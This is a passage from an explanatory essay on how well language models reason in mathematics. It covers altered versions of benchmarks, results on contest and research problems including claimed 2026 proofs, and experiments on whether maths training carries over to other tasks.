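The two kinds of drop have different uses. Random variants are better for estimating how often a model will solve an ordinary problem of this type. The search is more useful when a rare failure would be serious, because it can find versions that the model gets wrong. It can't give the usual success rate, since it selects failures. A developer who publishes only the best of many results creates the opposite bias.

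Many of the failures the search finds are arithmetic mistakes, and training can remove some of them. Mondorf and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on variants it had answered incorrectly, then tested it on templates not used in training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of those variants, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. The test questions were ones the search had explored, so the model did improve on difficult cases. Developers can therefore prepare a model for altered questions much as they can for the originals.

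### Changing the story but keeping the sums

When a question's numbers are changed, scores may drop because the arithmetic is harder. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, avoid this by rewriting the story but keeping the numbers, the calculation and the answer. For instance, a problem about a spreading plague becomes one about a rumour or a fire. Language models wrote the new versions, a program checked that the numbers matched, and two people reviewed each question the researchers used.

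They applied the same treatment to questions from GSM-Symbolic and from GSM-PLUS, a collection of GSM8K questions that Li and colleagues altered in eight ways. They then tested 12 models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The newest were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, both from 2025. The table gives the drop from GSM8K in percentage points, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 at medium effort.

| Change | Average | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
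|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording only | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| New story | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| GSM-PLUS | 5.4 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| New names and numbers, and new story | 8.3 | 7.6 | 11.8 |
| GSM-PLUS and new story | 13.5 | 9.1 | 18.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered these models' scores by only a couple of points on average, and GPT-5's score barely dropped. Combining changes lowered scores much more, even for GPT-5.1. Models designed for reasoning did only slightly better than the others.

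The size of the larger drops depends heavily on how Singh and colleagues selected the questions. They first gave each new version to three other models. When all three solved a version, the researchers kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's, reasoning that it might otherwise be too easy. This removed many easy questions from the altered sets, but the researchers did not filter the originals in the same way. Under the strictest setting, which discarded every version that all three models solved, the average drop on the combined changes rose to about 28% of the original score. A fair estimate of the effect of a new story would need versions that nobody had selected for difficulty.

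Some of the altered questions are also faulty. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun takes $1,100 to a store, buys four crackers at $0.25 each and some pretzels at $1 each, and leaves with $11 in change. He spends $1,089, including $1 on crackers, so he buys 1,088 pretzels. In another version, Priya "spent $1100" on vegetable baskets and four fruit baskets at the same prices, and had 1% of her money left as change. The method requires the answer to stay 1,088. Taken literally, however, the wording means that Priya spent the full $1,100, so she bought 1,099 vegetable baskets. Singh and colleagues present this as an example of wording that models find harder, but a model that answers 1,099 has read the question correctly.

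The researchers did find more direct signs of memorisation while checking the questions. Some faulty versions accidentally required a different calculation, yet models still gave the answer to the original problem. A model working only from the text it was given would be unlikely to do this.

### Interpreting a drop

For claim 2, the score on the altered questions matters more than the size of the drop. A model that falls from 95% to 90% when the numbers change is still better at such problems than one that stays at 75%. The drop is mainly useful for judging how far the published score overstates the model's ability.

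Scores can drop because the altered questions are harder, with larger numbers, extra steps or ambiguous wording. Before attributing a drop to memorisation, researchers can check for this by giving both sets of questions to people, as they did for GSM1k. The number of different templates is a better guide than the number of variants to how much of the drop could be chance. It also matters whether the researchers drew the variants at random, filtered them or searched for failures.

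The wrong answers are often more informative than the average. If a model gives the answer to the original question, it has probably memorised it. If it sets up the calculation correctly but gets the arithmetic wrong, letting it use a calculator should remove most of the drop. If it applies the old method to a problem where that method fails, the weakness is more serious for claim 3. Reading 20 or 30 wrong answers will also reveal faults in the answer key.

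People do worse on altered questions too. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that people's scores would vary very little on such simple arithmetic, but they didn't test any people. In Blessing and Ross's algebra experiments, graduates of a specialist maths school scored 13 points lower with misleading stories than with neutral ones. A separate group given neutral stories with irrelevant information added scored 19 points below those given the stories without it. That is about the same as o1-preview's drop when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses, though the match is partly a coincidence because the problems and conditions were different. Still, if the graduates can reason, a drop of this size can't show that a model is incapable of reasoning.

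If a model's score stays about the same when the names and numbers in the questions change, that is good evidence for claim 2. It adds little support for claim 3, because the model can still solve every altered question with the method it already knew.

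## Trying mathematics that no course prepares for

Research questions, unsolved problems and problems that require an original proof are better tests of claim 3, that a model can handle unfamiliar mathematics. The strong form of the template argument is that models succeed only on questions whose structure they have practised. If so, their scores should fall sharply as problems get further from school and university courses, and no model should solve a problem that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

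This was a fair description of the results in mid-2025. The scores come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*. xAI, which makes the Grok models, paid Epoch AI to study Grok 4, its newest model at the time.

| Kind of question | Grok 4's score |
|---|---|
| School contests with short answers | 88% |
| Proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 12%, or 21% with a different prompt |
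| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 | 12% and 14% in two runs |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 1 problem out of 48 |

The later rows are also harder for people, so the drop doesn't by itself show that Grok 4 relied on templates. Some of the drop on proofs came from how it answered. Most of its responses only stated a result, and it wrote longer arguments when given a prompt that xAI had used in training. Even then, its best mark for any single proof was three out of seven.

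### Contest proofs

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each set six problems, and experts mark each proof out of seven. Epoch AI rates school contest problems on a rough scale from 1, an easy word problem, to 10, the hardest ever set. AIME problems fall between 2 and 6, and olympiad problems between 7 and 9. Olympiad problems use school mathematics, but the harder ones require the solver to come up with something new.

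No model did well at first on the USAMO of March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). By July, publicly available models had solved only the two easiest problems, and Google's unreleased Deep Think system had solved one more. xAI reported a score of 62% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, but xAI did the marking itself. MathArena gave GPT-5.5 a score of 98% on the 2026 exam, about a year after the first poor results.

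The best-known olympiad result is less informative. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six IMO problems, enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI argued that this revealed little about progress because of the mix of difficulty in the problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of every IMO problem on a scale where 30 means medium-hard, 40 means hard and 50 means "brutal". He rated the five problems that the models solved 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth 50.

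Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem with a difficulty rating of 30, and AlphaProof, Google's specialised proof system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so a model could have improved a great deal within that range without scoring higher. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each model produced five proofs without a logical gap and had only one chance to submit. The rating of the hardest problem a model solved is more useful for judging its olympiad score than the colour of its medal.

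### How the models reached their answers

Epoch AI also read Grok 4's solutions, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the model had an original idea. In one AIME problem from 2025, the parabola y = x² − 4 is rotated 60° anticlockwise about the origin, and the solver has to find where the original and rotated curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 worked out the equation of the rotated curve, combined it with the original and solved the resulting fourth-degree equation. It is quicker to notice that the rotation has the same effect on this parabola as a reflection in a certain line. The crossing point must lie on that line, which leaves only a quadratic to solve. Other leading models also used the longer method.

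Another contest problem was about a line through two random points in a hexagon. The organisers' solution builds up neatly from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon. Grok 4 instead described every possible line with four coordinates and worked out a quadruple integral. It was the first model to solve the problem in MathArena's tests.

A solver who can reliably use general tools such as coordinates and calculus will get through many problems without having seen anything similar, so long calculation isn't the same as template matching. But these tools don't work on every problem. In one from the 2024 IMO, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that contains hidden monsters, and the task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. The answer is three, and reaching it takes a clever strategy that routine calculation won't produce.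 Epoch AI gave Grok 4 the problem ten times, and it failed every time. Several times it gave the right number with a strategy that doesn't work, and a test that marks only final answers would have counted those attempts as correct.

Grok 4 also relied heavily on background knowledge. Grok 4 Heavy got further than earlier models on one of the hardest USAMO problems by connecting it to Gabriel graphs, an established topic that the contestants had probably never heard of. Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, two mathematicians Epoch AI hired, were impressed by how well Grok 4 searched the mathematical literature, but they thought its proofs were inadequate for research. Naskręcki found that some were very convincing but wrong.

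Models of that period could also fail at much easier mathematics. Vatter's *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* compares two problems that he gave to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model from 2025. The first, which takes years of university courses to approach, was to find the proportion of prime numbers that have the form x² + 3y². The model outlined a correct argument and got the right answer, one half. The second was an exercise that Vatter sets for first-year students: if you choose n + 1 numbers from the list 1 to 2n + 1, prove that two of them have no common factor above 1. The model never proved this in dozens of attempts.

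GPT-5 Instant always began by pairing neighbouring numbers, which never share a factor. This gives n pairs and leaves one number over. The model then either left out that last number or relied on the false claim that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one (9 and 6 share 3). The pairing completely solves a very similar problem in which the list stops at 2n and no number is left over. The mistake therefore closely resembles the errors on altered questions, where models kept using a familiar method after it had stopped working. A slower version, GPT-5 Thinking, usually started the same way but identified the flaw and eventually found a different proof.

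Vatter's students who can handle advanced material rarely get the basics wrong. It is unsafe to assume the same of a model, even though the specific errors seen in 2025 may have since disappeared.

### Research-level questions

FrontierMath's hardest tier gives the clearest record of progress beyond contest problems. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3% in July 2025, when most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two later runs of GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in each run and eight different problems across the two.

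| Date | Model | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (revised test) |

The last score comes from the version that Epoch AI released after correcting or removing 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Faulty problems may have held the earlier scores down. Suppose 42% of the 48 old Tier 4 problems, about 20, had wrong answer keys, so that no model could get credit for them. On the other 28, the three earlier models would have scored 11%, 21% and 54%. Even under this generous assumption, most of the rise is real. It also extends beyond one company, since OpenAI lists three Anthropic models with scores between 73.2% and 87.8% on the revised test.

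Most of these problems are private, access to them explains little of Astra's score, and no textbook contains many similar ones. Astra is therefore unlikely to have scored 97.6% by applying familiar templates. But each problem has a single answer that a program can check, and its author already knew that a solution existed.

A project called First Proof tests AI systems on proofs instead. Mathematicians contributed ten problems from their own research that they had solved but never published. Four systems wrote ordinary proofs, and a pool of thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing which system had written them. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Ten problems is a small sample, but models can probably handle some research questions that don't have numerical answers.

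### The Navier–Stokes problem

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, because no complete solution exists. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, treating them as perfectly continuous. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach unlimited speed in a finite time under these equations. No real fluid can do this, so the equations stop describing the fluid at such a point, which is called a singularity.

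OpenAI's system proved that a singularity can form in a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. Its example is a vortex that narrows and stretches as it spins faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

The search used about 10,000 agents running at the same time, each a copy of an unreleased model that worked through the task with tools and exchanged messages with other agents. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

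OpenAI's staff directed the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When a group of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents working on other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

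The agents also had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved. By 2023 they had made the method work for a fluid without viscosity, but only with an irregular outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's solution relied heavily on their work and the main remaining step was to make the force smooth.

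Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close behind or ahead, depending on the version of the problem. They had solved related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw this work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, although it considers this unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly. Even a test on an open problem can therefore be mildly contaminated, because parts of a solution may exist before anyone publishes the whole.

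### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how often prime numbers occur. The function equals zero at infinitely many points and, according to the hypothesis, all of them lie on one line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. If this is true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value.

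In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but had raised the known lower bound on the proportion of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof he had found with Claude. He chose the general approach, which carried over two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude went well beyond his guidance in the final stages.

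Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, which nobody could check by reading. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

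These checks establish that the proof is correct, but not how original it is. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof is still too long and rough for mathematicians to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

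### Counting the failures

Two famous successes are weak evidence of how often models succeed. In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained about AI results in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that companies often leave out the cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to answer most of these objections. Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems posed by Paul Erdős, a prolific twentieth-century mathematician. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom therefore chose 68 open conjectures that seemed especially difficult and interesting, each worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Five models had one attempt each to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean.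 Each attempt had a limit of 72 hours and a budget of $300, with no human help or internet access.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
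| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be made as small as you like. Bloom studied the proof and found that he could restate it more naturally in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

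No human mathematician had solved any of these problems, and many had been open for decades, so a score of 3% doesn't necessarily support the template argument. The score is also likely to be an underestimate, because a model could find a correct argument and then run out of money while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to a geometry problem that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines of Lean.

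By 29 October, after about two months, 17 of the 68 problems (a quarter) had solutions, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many attempts or how much computing those proofs took.

Other projects with a known number of attempts also had mixed results. A formal proof-search agent tried 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the improvements with a few months' work.

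The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the suspicion that somebody chose the problem after seeing the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that earlier successes might have been famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, whereas people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. We still need a success rate, because a company may attempt several problems for each one it solves. OpenAI's September effort, for example, began with all the open Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, and the company announced a solution to one.

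Mathematicians' papers offer some evidence that doesn't depend on company announcements. Epoch AI found that 25% of new maths preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to mention it.

### What remains of the template argument

The strong form of the argument is wrong for mathematics. Models have solved private research problems, written acceptable proofs of unpublished results and settled questions that no one had answered before. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that solutions to open problems often combine techniques from the literature, but so do most proofs by people. A defender could count every such combination as a template on a larger scale, but then the argument would no longer imply that models will fail at anything.

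A weaker version may still be true: models do best where the literature supplies most of the ingredients, as Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work did for Navier–Stokes, and worse where a problem needs an idea with few precedents. The results so far can't settle this, partly because experts have only begun to work through the proofs.

Machine checking also affects how much a success implies, because it lets a system solve a great problem even when almost all its attempts fail. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a correct proof, at least one would succeed about 63% of the time, and a checker could pick it out from the failures. This calculation is only an illustration, since real agents share ideas, and it doesn't explain every success. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt. The number of tries clearly mattered for problems 548 and 571, which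 it solved once in three attempts. Someone who asks a model a question once and can't check the answer should expect less than the headlines suggest.

Solving problems is also only one part of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what to prove is often much harder than proving it. People had already stated the Navier–Stokes problem, the Riemann hypothesis and all 68 Erdős problems, so a model working on them does not have to come up with the question.

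Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's research results an existence proof, meaning they show what some AI system can do. These results support claim 3 for the strongest systems of late 2026, but not for other models with high AIME scores. A small model trained heavily on contest questions might match GPT-6 Astra on AIME and solve nothing on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the evidence for claim 3 has to come from harder tests of the same model, run with a similar budget and similar tools.

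## Testing whether skill in maths carries over to other tasks

A model that solves research problems in maths might still be poor at reading a contract or repairing a program. Claim 4 is that a model with a high maths score can handle other reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Researchers can test this by training a copy of a model on maths alone, then comparing the copy with the original on other tasks. If the copy has become better at programming, for example, its skill in maths has carried over.

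Comparing a model with a copy that has had extra maths training gives stronger evidence than comparing different finished models. The copy and the original differ only in that training, so any difference in their other scores must come from the training or from chance. Finished models with high maths scores tend to do well on other tests too, but they are often larger, and their developers may have trained them on more code and science. Any of these differences could explain the good results elsewhere.

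The experiments measure whether a developer who works only on a model's maths also improves its other abilities. This is a narrower question than claim 4, because a developer can make a model good at both maths and law by training it on both, even if neither helps the other. If work on maths alone doesn't improve other abilities, a rise in the maths score is no reason to expect a rise anywhere else.

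### An audit of existing models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 open models that developers had already trained for reasoning. They compared these with their starting models on 12 benchmarks in three groups:

- **Maths:** MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.
- **Other reasoning:** programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA Diamond), planning (ACPBench) and exams for health professionals (HeadQA).
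- **Tasks that need little reasoning:** answering questions about a passage (CoQA), following precise instructions (IFEval), spotting invented information (HaluEval) and common sense about time (MC-TACO).

For each group, they calculated the average relative gain:

gain = average of (new score − old score) / old score

They then defined a Transferability Index for each of the two groups outside maths:

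index = (gain in that group / gain in maths) × 100

An index of 50 means that the group's scores rose half as much, in relative terms, as maths scores. A negative index means that the group's scores fell while maths scores rose.

Huan and colleagues list 15 of the models individually, nine trained by supervised fine-tuning and six by reinforcement learning. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index, and the sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −7.

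According to the paper's summary, most models that succeed in maths fail to transfer their gains. This is true for tasks that need little reasoning, but 14 of the 15 models had a positive index on reasoning tasks outside maths, which are the tasks that matter for claim 4.

### The same questions, taught in two ways

The audited models had different starting points and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 maths problems. They trained one copy to imitate long worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, after removing those with wrong answers. They trained another using reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

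| Test | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
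| HaluEval | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Both copies became much better at maths. The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved on every other test, while the fine-tuned copy got worse at programming and at all four tasks that need little reasoning.

With reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four maths tests average 175.9%. The gains on the other four tasks are 182% for CoQA, 9% for MC-TACO, 1% for IFEval and 14% for HaluEval, an average of 51.6%. This gives an index of 51.6 / 175.9 × 100 = 29.3. The index for the fine-tuned copy is −41.2.

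Nearly all of the 29.3 comes from CoQA, where the original model scored only 10%, so a rise of 18 points counts as a 182% gain. Without CoQA, the index would be under 5. Because the index exaggerates gains from very low starting scores, the raw scores are a better guide.

The fine-tuned copy scored 2.3% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50% because the questions have yes-or-no answers. The copy probably failed to give its answers in the required form, which is a real problem for users but a different one from losing knowledge.

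An analysis of the models' wording supports the same conclusion. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the copy trained by reinforcement learning used only 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. The fine-tuned copy used 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long maths solution. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it can leave most of its behaviour unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy someone else's way of writing, which can then appear in its emails too.

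However, imitation doesn't always make a model worse at other tasks. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined LIMO, a model fine-tuned on just 817 long maths solutions. LIMO beat its starting model on all six tests of reasoning and coding outside maths, and its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. The researchers also had GPT-4o shorten the solutions used to train a similar model. A model trained on the shortened solutions did worse than the starting model on five of the six tests.

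The long solutions contain checks and second attempts, and LIMO also wrote long answers on other subjects. Its answers to one set of logic questions grew from about 410 tokens to 2,300. Writing this way helps with hard reasoning but can hurt performance on tasks that call for a brief reply. In the audit by Huan and colleagues, LIMO had an index of 17 on other reasoning tasks and −7 on tasks that need little reasoning.

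Who wrote the solutions also seems to matter. *ROSS* (2026) reports that when a 35-billion-parameter model was trained further on its own maths solutions, its scores rose on all three tests of programming and instruction-following. They rose further when the researchers simply fine-tuned the model on all its successful attempts.

### Comparing the steps of reasoning

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, were less optimistic about reinforcement learning. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: maths, code, or questions that depend on specialist knowledge. The maths copy gained 3.1 percentage points on maths tests and lost 1.8 points on the other tests. It improved at code but did worse on a group of tests covering law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

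When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it gained 6.5 points in maths and 1.4 points elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the change in maths and the change elsewhere was about 5 points for both models. For claim 4, it matters more that the Llama model got better outside maths while the earlier model got worse.

They suggest that transfer depends on whether two areas involve similar reasoning, and they tried to measure this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 tasks from their benchmarks, and GPT-4o labelled each step of its reasoning as, for example, restating the question, setting up, planning, carrying out a step, considering cases or checking. The researchers then compared the mix of steps in each pair of areas using the Jeffreys divergence:

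J = sum of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the shares of steps of a given type in the two areas, and the sum runs over all types. J is zero when both areas have the same mix of steps. If planning made up 20% of the steps in one area and 10% in the other, and all the other steps were of a single type, J would be about 0.08.

The divergence was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and knowledge questions, and 0.69 between code and knowledge questions. These figures fit the finding that maths training helped with code but not with knowledge questions.

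The measure can't fully explain transfer, because it is the same in both directions, yet the copy trained on knowledge questions improved at maths while the copy trained on maths got worse at knowledge questions. The labels are also broad. "Carrying out a step" covers both solving an equation and applying a legal rule, which may require quite different abilities.

### Puzzles, code and logic

Even programming doesn't always benefit from training in maths. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 maths problems. The model's average score on two puzzle tests rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average on two coding tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%.

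The results behind these averages varied widely between tests. On the two coding tests, the model improved from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but dropped from 65% to 39% on MBPP. Most of the puzzle gain came from a set of logic puzzles on which the original model had scored 0.3%. When the researchers started from a version of the model that could already follow instructions, its score on those puzzles fell slightly, from 31.5% to 29.7%, but its score on "knights and knaves" problems, where the solver has to work out who is lying, rose from 10% to 25%. Scores could also drop severely when the prompt layout in testing differed from the one in training.

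Yang, Wang and colleagues tested transfer in every direction between four areas in *When Domains Interact* (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one area. The logic problems were again knights-and-knaves puzzles. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
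| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on any kind of task raised the maths score by at least 18 points, but the model became good at logic or puzzles only after training on that same kind of problem. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a great deal of maths in pretraining but much less logic and puzzle material, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its skill in maths.

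The starting scores also suggest that much of the improvement in the table probably came from the model learning to complete its answers in a form that the marking program accepted. Before training, the model got about 10% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would get 25%, and after maths training it was still below 20%. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured 43.4% on the Diamond subset of GPQA and 71.6% on MATH-500 for the same untrained model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model got about 40% on MATH-500 before training.

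A later study, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), found nearly the opposite pattern. Maths was the most useful area to train on and improved every other area tested, while training on other areas either didn't help maths or made it worse. These results are bounds on accuracy, not ordinary test scores, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. It would be unwise to rely on either pattern as a general rule.

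### Can one explanation cover all of this?

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the central experiment with essentially the same maths problems and two different starting models. The table gives the change in percentage points after reinforcement learning on maths alone.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
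| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| CoQA | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval | −6.7 | −1.0 |

Of the 14 tests outside maths, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. Gemma had gained very little in maths, so it had little to transfer. Cheng and colleagues found losses for Qwen on IFEval and HaluEval, where Huan and colleagues found small gains. On ACPBench, the untrained model scored 54.3% this time, compared with 10.7% before, so the gain shrank from 55 points to 12.

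Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses as a change in which strategies the model chooses:

1. To answer a question, a model in effect picks a strategy and then carries it out. It might reason step by step, try every case or reply at once.
2. Reinforcement learning on maths makes the strategies that lead to correct maths answers more likely.
3. The change spreads to other questions, and it spreads most to those that the model represents internally in a similar way to the maths problems.
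4. If the favoured strategies also work on a new question, the model does better on it. If the question needs a strategy that has become rare, the model does worse.

In a simplified mathematical model of long training, only the favoured strategies survive, and they keep their original proportions:

chance of a working strategy = P(favoured and works) / P(favoured)

Both probabilities on the right are for the original model. Suppose it reasons step by step 50% of the time, tries every case 30% of the time and replies at once 20% of the time, and that maths training removes only the last strategy. On a science question that only step-by-step reasoning can solve, the chance of choosing a strategy that works rises from 50% to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. On a task that requires an immediate reply, it falls from 20% to zero.

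One of the losses on ToolUse looks much like this. The task was to request five facts about axolotls from another program with a single command. The original model did this correctly, but the trained model issued the same command, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the command, so its answer was wrong. On a HaluEval question, however, the trained model made a factual error. It replied in the required format but accepted a false claim about which of two magazines had started first, even though the background text contained the date it needed.

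Cheng and colleagues also looked for the change in strategies directly. They had each model answer 240 questions 16 times each, and a language model grouped the answers by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question, though the original might have used it in a larger sample.

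The same reasoning explains why supervised fine-tuning tends to do more damage. Reinforcement learning rewards any strategy that reaches the right answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the solutions provided. The harm should be greater when those solutions come from a model very different from the one being trained. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned both models on solutions by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths and Qwen got worse on ten.

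This account can fit all the earlier findings. Step-by-step reasoning is useful for code and science, while knights and knaves puzzles may need a particular method that is rarely useful for maths problems. The account could also explain why results vary with the starting model. But nobody has measured which strategies each test needs or how similarly the model processes the questions. Without those measurements, the account fits almost any pattern of gains and losses, and developers can't use it to predict which abilities maths training will improve.

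### How far the experiments reach

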